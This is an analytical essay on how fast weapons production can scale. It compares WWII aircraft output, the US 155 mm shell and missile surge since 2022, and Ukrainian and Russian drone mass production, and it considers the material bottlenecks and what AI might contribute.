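In 1940, about one in seven American workers was unemployed, a much higher share than today, so factories could find workers more easily. By August 1944, women made up 40% of the workforce in airframe plants (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1944). Managers broke skilled jobs into small tasks that newcomers could learn, but many newcomers left, and in 1942 aircraft firms had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce. AGI could raise unemployment by displacing office workers, and it could coach them through unfamiliar factory jobs, but they would still have to move to the factories and stay there.

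The weapons were also simpler. A P-51 fighter cost about $51,000 in 1945, or around $0.9 million in today's money, which is less than the price of one JASSM, a single-use cruise missile. The cheap cruise missiles that the Air Force now wants would bring production closer to the wartime model, if their makers can keep to the target price.

Finally, the designs already existed or were well under way. Engineers had started work on all twelve of the main combat aircraft in the official history before Pearl Harbor. AI could most easily meet this condition today, but during the war a steady flow of better designs also caused problems. Manufacturers wanted to freeze their models, while pilots kept asking for more armour, fuel and guns. The Army Air Forces compromised by keeping basic models on the assembly lines and sending finished aircraft to separate modification centres, which employed more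 than 45,000 people at their peak. Many improvements to a modern weapon need only new software and would avoid most of this work, but a better engine or a larger fuel tank would still require changing the assembly line or rebuilding the weapon afterwards.

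## How fast did shell and missile output rise after 2022?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States tried to increase weapons production quickly. It mostly ordered more of the shells and missiles it already used, so engineers had little to invent. The years since are good evidence of how fast output can grow today when the designs are finished, although a country under attack would presumably try harder.

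### Artillery shells

The 155 mm shell, the standard heavy artillery round of NATO armies, is one of the simplest modern weapons. One plant forges a hollow steel body and another fills it with explosive. American factories made about 14,000 a month before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In September 2023, according to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Bill LaPlante, said output was 28,000 a month, double the rate of six or eight months earlier. He promised 100,000 a month in 2025.

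The Army then set dates for getting there, on a slide that Defense One (2024) described:

| Month | Planned shells a month | Reported shells a month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | – | 28,000 |
| April 2024 | 37,000 | 30,000 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | 40,000 (June) |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | – |
| March 2026 | – | 36,000 |

The April 2024 figure is a general's estimate in Defense One's *The goal of 100K artillery shells per month is back in sight* (2024). The latest figure comes from a July 2026 report by the Pentagon's Inspector General, which Altman (2026) quotes at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*.

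Output therefore grew about 2.6-fold in four years, and not at all in the last nine months of that period. American aircraft production grew 16-fold between 1940 and 1944, but with full mobilisation. Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026) reports that the Army's acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, gave Congress a higher figure of 56,000 shells a month in February 2026. The figures may differ because Ingraham meant capacity and the inspectors meant output.

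Funding was an obstacle at first. In November 2023 the Army warned that it would miss the target unless Congress passed emergency funding, according to Roaten (2023), writing for the defence publisher Janes. Congress passed it in April 2024, and the Army's vice chief of staff promised 100,000 shells a month by summer 2025. By June 2025 the Army had put nearly $5 billion into the effort (Defense One, 2025), but it still had to move the target to mid-2026, which a spokesman blamed on supply chains and raw materials, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

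The inspectors found that a shortage of steel shell bodies was limiting output, Army Times (2026) reports. The Army had planned for 101,000 bodies a month from four plants but was getting 46,000 in March 2026, according to the plant-by-plant figures in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The plant in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, made its planned 21,000. Scranton, also in Pennsylvania, made 15,000 instead of 35,000 because of trouble upgrading its equipment, and a Canadian plant made about 10,000 instead of 15,000. A new plant in Mesquite, Texas, was supposed to make 30,000 but made none.

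General Dynamics won the Mesquite contract in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024. The Army advertised the plant's "high levels of automation". The company had bought machinery for an older shell and adapted it to the current one, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials knew this was risky but expected it to be faster than waiting for new machines. By March 2026, after the Army had spent $469 million, the plant had produced no shell bodies that met specifications. General Dynamics will spend $200 million of its own money and replace the machinery, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites.

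The Army hopes to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028. If the other three plants also reach their planned combined output of 71,000, the total would be 100,000 a month, about three years late. The Army also expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by the end of 2027, but it would have too few bodies to use all of that capacity.

A plant in Arkansas provides part of the new filling capacity and should fill 50,000 shells a month when fully running, according to Shephard Media's *US and Europe continue moves to boost 155mm munitions production*. Another plant will replace a production line in Iowa that dates from the Second World War. The Army signed the $635 million contract for it in August 2025 (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*) and broke ground eleven months later.

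Production of a newer design has gone even worse. Peck (2026), in *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*, reports that the contractor has delivered 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026. This is only one product, but it is a reason to doubt that an AI-designed weapon would enter production smoothly.

Comparisons with Europe and Russia are less certain. The European Commission said in March 2024 that European firms had the capacity to make a million 155 mm shells a year and would reach two million by the end of 2025, but it did not give figures for actual output. For Russia, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in early 2024 that industry expected to make 2.1 million shells that year in the two main calibres. The consultancy Bain, working from public information, forecast 4.5 million, against 1.3 million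 for the United States and Europe together. Bain's Russian figure includes refurbished old shells, which may explain much of the gap between the two Russian estimates. Refurbishing is quick but can continue only while old stock remains. Even the lower Russian estimate exceeds Bain's figure for the United States and Europe combined.

### Why some missile lines grew and others did not

Missiles are harder to make than shells, but output of the most complicated missiles did not grow the slowest. To explain why, *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four guided weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine and that officials or manufacturers wanted to produce faster. The US Army manages all four, so differences between the services can't explain differences in their growth. Bryce Loidolt, a researcher at the National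 Defense University, took purchases and production rates from Army budget data and then traced the history of each production line.

| Weapon | Purchases before the invasion | Output, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile | No US order for 18 years | No new missiles for the US Army |
| Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile | Barely enough to keep the line going | Up 14% |
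| GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket | Over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021, including foreign orders | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor | Over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Up more than 100% |

The Army placed a $624 million order for new Stingers within 20 days of receiving emergency funds in May 2022. But some parts of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. The first estimate was that production could resume in 2023, but the Pentagon and the manufacturer later expected deliveries no earlier than mid-2026.

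Javelin's makers aimed to nearly double production, from 2,100 missiles a year to 3,960 by 2026, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The Army ordered more than 2,000 Javelins in May 2022 alone, but the production line was short of rocket motors, workers and test equipment, and its maximum rate fell after the invasion.

The GMLRS line had been busier, and its managers had found many of its problems before the war. They had bought a lifetime supply of a guidance chip, and by 2021 the manufacturer was building up a second supplier of rocket motors. Output reached 14,000 rockets. All buyers together had ordered only 26,000 over five years, so this must be a yearly figure, though Loidolt's article gives it as monthly.

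The PAC-3 MSE interceptor benefited most from earlier decisions. Lockheed Martin began expanding the plant in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the company already planned to make 500 interceptors a year. Production reached an annual rate of 550 earlier than the company had projected. The programme also had a schedule for redesigning the missile as its parts became obsolete.

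Loidolt concludes that purchases made before the crisis, and the accompanying investments, explain which lines grew. Steady orders keep suppliers in business and reveal obsolete parts early enough to replace them. The emergency money and faster contracts of 2022 came too late to explain the differences in growth.

The argument is persuasive, but it rests on four cases, which Loidolt acknowledges are neither a random sample nor perfectly comparable. Buyers ordered many more GMLRS rockets than PAC-3 interceptors, yet GMLRS output grew less, so the size of earlier purchases can't be the whole explanation. The plant expansion may have mattered more. The Army may also have bought, and invested in, the weapons it thought most important, in which case the orders did less to raise output than it seems.

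The period is also short. New missiles arrive two to four years after a contract, so money spent in 2022 could hardly have raised output much by 2024. Loidolt accepts that crisis spending may still produce results later. Shell output, which the study leaves out, suggests that it can, because the Inspector General attributes its growth partly to plant upgrades that emergency money largely paid for. But the Pentagon had a similar warning after a mobilisation exercise in 1982, when it concluded that a six-month surge "would yield only a negligible increase in production."

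### Replacing the missiles fired at Iran

The 39-day campaign against Iran in 2026 put more pressure on the same production lines. CSIS estimates how much of each missile stock American forces used, and Cancian and Park estimate when it will return to its pre-war level:

| Missile | Share of stock used | Back to pre-war level |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | About a third | Late 2030 |
| Patriot | About half | After May 2029 |
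| THAAD | About half | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6, ship-launched interceptors | About a third | Early 2029 |
| JASSM | About a third | Several months to a year |
| Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) | About half | A few months |

PrSM recovers quickly mainly because the Army had only just started buying it and had few to lose. Comparing JASSM with Tomahawk is more informative. American forces fired more than 1,000 of each, and new orders for the two take about equally long. But at the average purchase rates of the past decade, the campaign used up a little over two years of JASSM purchases and almost twelve years of Tomahawk purchases. The JASSM line already seems to be running at its surge rate, and missiles from past orders will soon replace those fired. Loidolt found much the same pattern in a study that included neither missile.

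Cancian and Park expect that reaching the levels war planners want will take several more years after the old stocks are replaced. Other countries are waiting for the same missiles, and Japan's order for 400 Tomahawks may be late because the Pentagon wants to refill its own stocks first.

### Promised capacity and actual orders

The Pentagon has responded by signing framework agreements with missile makers. McGinn and Dilts of CSIS report that these would raise yearly capacity for PAC-3 MSE from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030, and roughly quadruple it for THAAD (to 400) and PrSM (to about 550).

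CSIS researchers disagree about the figure of 2,000 PAC-3 missiles a year. Cancian and Park call it the surge rate that Lockheed Martin could reach with its existing tooling and buildings, whereas McGinn and Dilts treat it as capacity the company still has to add. Three shifts, each producing the current baseline of 650, would make 1,950, which might be where the surge figure comes from. But Lockheed has committed more than $9 billion to expanding its munitions capacity, including a new centre at its site in Arkansas, and the PAC-3 contract supports a 50% increase in jobs there. The company probably wouldn't need all this if extra shifts were enough. Suppliers of seekers and rocket motors would also have to triple their output. It is therefore safer to read 2,000 as a target for 2030.

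The Pentagon asked for 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in its 2027 budget. Making them would take almost ten years at 650 a year with half going abroad, but about 19 months at 2,000 a year with all of them going to the United States.

In a framework agreement, the Pentagon only states how many missiles it intends to order over up to seven years, so that the company can justify investing in factories, workers and suppliers. Congress must still provide the money each year, and the Pentagon must then sign a contract. Of the 3,203 interceptors, 92% depended on a separate budget bill that Congress might not pass. The production goals also include missiles for foreign buyers.

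Some of the promises have since become contracts. In June 2026 the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin up to $35 billion for THAAD, and in July it raised the PAC-3 award to as much as $58.6 billion. A $22.9 billion Tomahawk contract followed in August. The THAAD award and most of the PAC-3 award let work begin before the two sides agree on a price. Companies with framework agreements reported 31% more capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

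Deliveries have risen much less. PAC-3 MSE production rose from 550 a year in the period that Loidolt studied to 600 or 650 in 2026. Missiles arriving now were mostly funded by budgets from before fiscal 2024, so contracts signed in 2026 should start to affect deliveries around 2028 to 2030. Marine Corps Times (2026) reports that a separate CSIS study in July 2026 found improvement, but that production lead times and stockpiles still had "a long way to go".

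It is also unclear whether the Pentagon is expanding the right production lines. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, finds that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking production and money to the number of munitions it needs. The drive to make more 155 mm shells, for example, was not based on the military's total requirement. No office is in charge of fixing the shortages, and the Pentagon doesn't regularly check its central munitions data against the services' own records. GAO warns that the Pentagon could end up investing in more munitions than it needs. *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials largely agreed with GAO's recommendations.

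AI could help with some of this quite soon, because reconciling inventories and comparing production plans with war plans is information work. But somebody would still have to give an office the authority to act on the results, and the services would have to accept its decisions.

### Money, contracts, parts and machines

How much time AI could have saved depends on what caused each delay. Years of low spending caused much of the Tomahawk shortage. Better forecasts might not have helped, because the services knew munitions were important and still tended to cut them to pay for ships and aircraft, which last for decades and are more visible. Money became less of a constraint after 2022, although the shell programme lost several months waiting for Congress.

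During the crisis, the Army took less than three weeks to order Stingers, but the earliest deliveries were expected about four years after that. If AI had written the contract instantly, it would have shortened the wait by little more than 1%. AI could save more time in ordinary years, when a JASSM contract takes six months.

AI looks more promising for dealing with obsolete parts. It could search old drawings for components that are about to disappear from the market and design replacement parts for a seeker much faster than a small team of engineers. This might have avoided much of Stinger's three-year delay, but how much is uncertain because the missile was also waiting for rocket motors, and a redesigned part still needs qualification.

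Machinery problems caused most of the shortfall in shell production. Mesquite and Scranton accounted for 50,000 of the 55,000 steel bodies missing each month as of March 2026, because equipment did not work as required or upgrades were late. Officials knew in 2022 that adapting the Mesquite machinery was a gamble, but they took it because they thought new machines would take longer. A good simulation might have shown them that the machinery would be hard to adapt, but a faster way to build new machines would have helped them more.

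## Why has drone output grown faster than missile output?

After Russia invaded Ukraine, output from the four American missile lines that Loidolt compared either stayed flat or rose, at most to slightly more than double. Over roughly the same years, Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones a year to making millions. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using live video from the drone's camera. Russia built up mass production of the Geran, a much larger attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed-136.

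### Ukrainian output

| Year | Drones of all kinds | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A few thousand | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2023 | 600,000–800,000 | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.2–2 million |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 3 million |
| 2026 | 5–10 million | – |

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives most of the totals, and Just Security gives the FPV figures for 2022 and 2025. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives the lower total for 2023. Early counts are poor because charities and military units ordered many drones themselves. The research group StateWatch left those orders out and found only 1,200 drones in 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

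Estimates of Ukraine's drone output for 2026 differ widely. The government planned to make 7 million drones, and in July President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts cited by TechRadar expect 5 or 6 million. Zelensky may have been describing capacity rather than output. In January, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity for FPV drones alone at more than 8 million a year.

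Deliveries and contracts better show what the army gets. It received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). The defence ministry's purchasing agency supplied 2.4 million of them. By October 2026 the agency had ordered 54% more FPV drones than in all of 2025 (h.ua, 2026, *Міноборони*). If the agency's 2025 orders roughly matched its deliveries that year, this would be about 3.7 million drones, which fits the analysts' estimate better than Zelensky's. The ministry also announced that deliveries had risen 3.7-fold. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) treats this as growth in production, but deliveries also rise when the state takes over purchases that charities used to make.

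Larger and more specialised drones are made in far smaller numbers. In early 2026, Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, which ram or blow up other drones. Zelensky said in August that long-range strike drones averaged 300 a day and that the goal was 1,000. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) treats these as production figures, though he may have meant launches. Making 300 a day would add up to about 110,000 a year, or roughly 2% of all Ukrainian drones.

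### Gerans and Iskanders

Russia makes both Geran drones and Iskander ballistic missiles for the same war, so comparing their output avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison between Ukraine and the United States.

| Period | Gerans a month | Iskander ballistic missiles a month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | – | 3 |
| 2023 | 86 (plan for January to July) | 30 (November) |
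| April 2024 | About 400 | – |
| December 2025 to early 2026 | 5,500 | 50 |
| Mid to late 2026 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 60 |

Russia began by assembling drones from Iranian kits, so its factory could deliver them before it had learned to make them. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) describes a contract for 6,000 Geran drones by September 2025: 600 from Iranian parts, 1,332 with Russian airframes, and 4,068 with both Russian airframes and Russian engines. By April 2024 the factory had supplied about 4,500 drones and was making almost 20 each working day, twice the contract rate, according to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*.

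CSIS reports that Russia produced more than 5,500 drones a month in early 2026, while FlightGlobal describes the same figure as capacity. Actual output was probably not far below that, since Russia was already launching over 6,000 drones a month in late 2025, though some of those may have been other models. The latest figure comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026), and may also include other models.

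Geran output grew about 14-fold in two years, while Iskander output grew by two-thirds, according to estimates collected by UNITED24 Media. But Iskander output had already grown tenfold by late 2023, so missile output can also rise steeply from a very low base.

### Counting in money

Comparing the number of drones and missiles produced exaggerates the difference in industrial effort. At $400 each, 3 million FPV drones cost $1.2 billion, which would buy about 920 JASSM cruise missiles. That is about 100 more than the US Air Force requested for fiscal 2027.

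Sales also grew much less than the number of drones produced. *Game of drones*, by the Warsaw research institute OSW (2025), reports that the Ukrainian drone industry's sales rose from 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022 to 42.9 billion in 2024. Sales thus tripled in two years, while production of the PAC-3 MSE interceptor more than doubled. Sales understate the drone industry's growth, because drones became cheaper and official statistics probably miss some workshops. A fair estimate of that growth is between the threefold rise in sales and the several-hundredfold rise in the number of drones.

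### Why drone lines could grow

Most of the supply chain for Ukraine's FPV drones already existed. OSW lists electric motors, lithium-ion batteries, cameras, antennas and circuits among the parts that Ukrainian makers buy, largely from China, where factories already made them in enormous numbers for consumer products. A missile maker that wants to double output, by contrast, has to persuade the few suppliers of rocket motors and seekers to double their own output.

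Small workshops could then turn these parts into drones. Ukraine registered 41 new aircraft companies in 2022 and 183 in 2024, and volunteers also assembled drones at home. Each workshop added output without waiting for a large factory, and Russia could not stop production by bombing a single site. Drones can also be mass-produced without small workshops. Russia's main Geran plant grew from two buildings in 2021 to 116, and CSIS reports that North Korea recruited up to 12,000 workers and engineers for it. The Ukrainian firm SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, according to its British partner Skycutter (Axios, *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026).

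The tools for making drones are simple too. A workshop can assemble an FPV drone with soldering irons, hand tools and perhaps a 3D printer. The Mesquite plant needed heavy forging machinery to make the steel body of a shell, and years later it still had none that worked properly. A Geran takes more equipment, including moulds for the airframe and machinery for the engine, but it doesn't need a large solid rocket motor.

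Early in the war, Ukrainian units could use drones that had gone through little formal qualification. In December 2024 the government began requiring certificates and expert assessments, partly because units were struggling with over 250 models built to different standards. OSW reports that the new rules lengthened procurement and delayed urgently needed drones. The looser rules had therefore saved time, but they also left soldiers with drones of very uneven quality.

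Units can also choose what to buy, and more than 500 of them order through DOT-Chain Defence, an online state marketplace that Ukraine launched in mid-2025. It now handles one in five drones that the purchasing agency buys, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*. Items in stock arrive in about eight days. The army also records video of hits on Russian drones, which helps it spread effective methods faster, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Feedback of this kind moves money towards makers whose drones work and limits how many useless ones the others build, though it doesn't make a factory faster.

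Buyers also tolerate more failures from drones than from missiles. OSW estimates that 60–80% of FPV strikes do not destroy their targets, so a unit needs an average of 2.5 to 5 drones for each target destroyed, which costs at most $2,000 at the prices above. No air force would accept that failure rate from a $1.3 million missile, so the missile needs better parts and more testing, which take time.

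The growth in drone output depended on demand as well as on the drones' design. Ukraine set aside about $18.5 billion in its 2025 budget for domestically made drones, and parliament added roughly $5 billion in July. Loidolt found that missile production lines with steady orders grew fastest. Drone orders were larger and more urgent than orders for Stinger or Javelin ever were.

### Two rounds of redesign

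One estimate cited by OSW is that jammers stopped up to 75% of drones on both sides in 2024. Ukrainian designers had already tried a drone in 2023 that trailed a thin optical fibre to carry video and commands, leaving no radio link to jam. They dropped it in favour of AI that would recognise the target and steer the drone for the last few hundred metres.

Russia introduced fibre-optic drones in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine successfully tested its own in March 2025 and delivered the first to units in April. In October OSW still judged that AI guidance needed more work before wide use, partly because the drones' camera video was too poor. Fibre was cruder than AI guidance, but factories could make it sooner. Ukraine's delay came mostly from pursuing the wrong design, and better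 advice might have shortened it.

Jet drones brought another round of redesign. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine began using interceptors at scale in the spring of 2026 and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones with them by May. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered Gerans, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine then had to refine new interceptors and mass-produce them. By late September it was shooting down 55% of the jet drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

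The redesign took longer than the jump from 350 to 1,500 in a month suggests. Russia first used jet Gerans in a large raid in July 2025, when it sent at least eight. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* puts the time from experiments to producing 3,000 a month at about two and a half years. Changing a radio or adding a spool of fibre can take only months, but a new engine and airframe took Russia almost as long as some missiles take to arrive after a contract is signed.

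### The American attempt

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap attack drones through four competitions, called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the competing drones. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gives a target of more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and a projected fall in unit price from $5,000 to about $3,000. McGinn and Dilts of CSIS put the target at 340,000, perhaps by adding up the planned orders from all four Gauntlets.

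The first competition ended in March 2026. Winners were due to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 ordered, and only three of eleven companies had finished, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). The Pentagon had not yet formally accepted some of the delivered drones. Roblin thinks the likely cause of the delay is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American law, which bars the military from using the cheap Chinese ones.

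The comparison with American firms is the best evidence that access to parts explains much of Ukraine's speed. Those firms had simple designs, orders and a Ukrainian example to copy, but lacked Ukraine's suppliers. Their drones also cost roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian ones, although the two prices may not cover the same equipment.

Even so, the winners delivered over 13,000 weapons within six months of the competition, while a JASSM contract takes 36 months to produce one missile. The drones also improved quickly. In the first round, only 24% reached 10 km. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that six months later, all eleven models the Pentagon tested at long distance flew 15 km. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more.

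American forces are also getting larger drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 1,300 long-range attack drones among this year's deliveries to the command for the Middle East. Almost all of the more than 25,000 systems in the headline are equipment for stopping enemy drones.

Cheap cruise missiles are further behind. The Air Force plans to request more than 27,000 over five years through its Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, which includes RAACM. The target price is about $218,000 per missile. It asked for 1,000 in 2027 and more than 5,000 in 2028, but as of August 2026 the first operational deliveries had not yet been made. A separate programme for missiles launched from containers on the ground has a target of 10,000 by the start of 2030.

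McGinn and Dilts conclude from budget documents that low-cost systems will arrive at scale before most of the complex ones. Their conclusion depends on planned dates, which the Army's plan for 155 mm shells shows can be unreliable. But even if the large deliveries of cheap missiles planned for 2028 slipped by a year, they would still come before PAC-3 production is due to reach 2,000 a year in 2030.

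### What cheap drones give up

Small drones most obviously sacrifice range. A drone that flies 15 km is useful only if its operators, or a vehicle carrying it, can get that close to the target. LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, flies about 500 miles but costs $55,000, over a hundred times as much as a Ukrainian FPV drone. Small drones can destroy vehicles by hitting weak points, but they carry far too little explosive to break open a deep bunker or reliably sink a large warship. Fibre-optic drones carry even less because they must also lift a spool of cable and a larger battery.

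Cheap drones also store poorly. Lithium batteries slowly lose capacity, and a radio can become nearly useless once the enemy learns to jam its frequencies. Ordinary FPV drones stockpiled in 2023 would have lost much of their usefulness by 2025. A missile's motor also ages, but manufacturers design missiles to be stored for years.

Small drones cannot stop a ballistic missile. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia still makes around 110 ballistic missiles a month despite its huge supply of drones. This is presumably because the missiles are much harder to intercept. OSW expects drones to complement conventional weapons and notes that Ukraine's long, heavily fortified front suits drones unusually well.

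### Would AI designs spread as quickly?

The evidence mostly suggests that AI-designed weapons would reach the field fastest if they resembled drones more than missiles or submarines, but the resemblance that matters is in their parts. Even a small, cheap AI-designed drone would be delayed if it needed a new kind of battery or sensor, because somebody would have to build a factory to make that part. Ordinary parts can also run short, as motors did for American firms.

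Russia took about three years to go from the first Geran drone kits to 5,500 drones a month, even though it had a finished Iranian design, foreign parts and a government willing to pay. That is slightly longer than the 31 months a new American aircraft plant took to reach full operation in the Second World War. Submarine production would be slower still to scale up, because the hull and reactor need specialised yards that small workshops could not replace.

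Designing only with available parts also limits what AI can contribute. Even the best drone made from consumer motors and batteries would have a short range and a small warhead, and Ukrainian engineers have already tried hundreds of models. AI might contribute more through software. Better target recognition could be installed on thousands of existing drones in days if their cameras and processors could support it.

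Cheap cruise missiles have a missile's range and are designed for quick production, so they will be a better test of whether AI could design powerful weapons that factories can produce almost as quickly as drones. This will be much more plausible if manufacturers deliver 1,000 of these missiles in 2027 and 5,000 in 2028.

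## Which materials and parts could hold production back?

Most of the American drone makers delivered late, probably because they couldn't get enough parts made outside China. Missile makers depend on more inputs, and many of those are harder to replace.

Take a missile with five inputs: an airframe, a rocket motor, a seeker, a warhead and a set of four small electric motors that move its fins. A factory receives enough of everything for 100 missiles a month. Its suppliers then double their deliveries of the first four inputs, but the maker of fin motors still sends only 400. The factory has enough of everything else for 200 missiles, and it still completes 100. The general rule is:

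missiles per month = the lowest value, across all parts, of (parts supplied per month ÷ parts needed per missile)

A very cheap part can hold up production. If a $1.3 million missile contained $500 worth of magnets, a 60-fold rise in their price would add only about 2% to the missile's cost, and an air force would pay it. The problem becomes serious when no qualified supplier has magnets to sell at any price.

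### Rare-earth magnets

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron are the strongest in wide use, so engineers choose them for small, powerful motors such as those that steer missiles and turn drone propellers. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium helps these magnets keep their strength when hot. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate even more heat.

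Miners dig up rare-earth ore, refiners separate the individual metals, and other plants turn those into alloy, powder and finally magnets. China's share is smallest in mining. It mines most of the world's rare earths but refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Andreas Urbanski puts China's share of permanent magnets at 90–98% in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*.

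Mining rare earths outside China does not by itself end dependence on Chinese refineries. MP Materials runs the only large American rare-earth mine, in California, and until 2025 it sent much of its ore concentrate to China for processing. Refining is difficult because the metals are so alike that a plant may need hundreds of successive chemical stages to separate them.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that China also accounts for over half of world demand for the rare earths used in magnets, which draws refineries to China and weakens the commercial case for building them elsewhere. Rhodium cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to develop. Magnet plants are quicker to build. MP Materials broke ground on one in Texas in 2022 and began trial production in early 2025.

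### Gallium, germanium, antimony and tungsten

Modern military radars use chips made with gallium. Germanium lets infrared light through, so it makes good lenses for heat-seeking sensors, and it is also used in optical fibre. China makes nearly all of the world's newly produced gallium and, by Rhodium's count, about 79% of the world's germanium.

Refiners get gallium mainly as a by-product of aluminium production and germanium as a by-product of zinc. They can add recovery equipment to an existing plant, which should be much faster than opening a mine. An Alcoa project in Western Australia aims to recover about 100 tonnes of gallium a year this way, roughly a tenth of world supply. But the amount of by-product depends on how much aluminium or zinc ore the plant processes, so a high gallium price alone can't raise output indefinitely.

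AI data centres and weapons both need germanium, which is used to make optical fibre. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack, according to Rhodium Group, and the armies in Ukraine use up kilometres of it with every fibre-optic drone.

Antimony hardens lead bullets, and one of its compounds goes into the primers that set off cartridges. Tungsten is very dense and hard, which suits it to armour-piercing rounds, warhead fragments and the cutting tools that shape metal parts in most weapons factories. China mines around four-fifths of the world's tungsten and at least half of its antimony, while the United States mines very little of either. The owner of Stibnite, a large antimony deposit in Idaho, applied for permits in 2016 and received the last major federal one in 2025. AI might have helped write the environmental studies, but official reviews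 and public objections took up much of those nine years.

### Explosives, rocket motors and chips

China is less important for explosives and propellants, but Western countries let their own plants close when orders fell. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and then relied on foreign suppliers, including one in Ukraine. In November 2024 the Army signed a $435 million contract for a TNT plant in Kentucky, which is planned to be finished in 2028. A single Army plant in Tennessee makes most of the military's RDX, a more powerful explosive. American rocket makers have long depended on one company in Utah for ammonium perchlorate, the oxidiser in most solid propellants. Explosives plants are also awkward to expand because they need wide gaps between buildings so that one accident doesn't set off another.

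Solid rocket motors were a problem for all four missile lines that Loidolt studied, including the fast-growing PAC-3 MSE. He cites an estimate that the motors' supply chains include about 1,000 lower-tier suppliers. Few civilian products use such motors, so a new maker depends on military orders, which rise and fall sharply. Its new suppliers also have to qualify.

Most chips in weapons are older, simpler types. Rhodium reports that these types make up nearly 90% of all chips sold and that China's share of their production rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025. The United States and its allies still lead in the high-grade versions for cars and industry and dominate most of the chip supply chain, so China has less control over chips than over magnets.

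Obsolescence is a bigger difficulty. A commercial chip may go out of production after a few years, while the missile that uses it stays in production for decades. Loidolt describes two remedies. The manufacturer can buy a lifetime supply of the chip before it is discontinued, as the GMLRS programme did, or engineers can redesign and requalify the part, as Stinger's engineers had to. A lifetime purchase is expensive and won't work for parts that deteriorate in storage.

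### Suppliers below the main contractors

A Pentagon study of 35 important munitions in the 2010s found that 98% of the critical components in the second and third tiers of their supply chains came from a single or sole source, according to Loidolt. A sole-source part has only one maker, while a single-source part has other possible makers but the buyer uses just one, which is easier to fix. The figure is about a decade old, and it may overstate the problem if parts were counted as critical partly because they had only one source.

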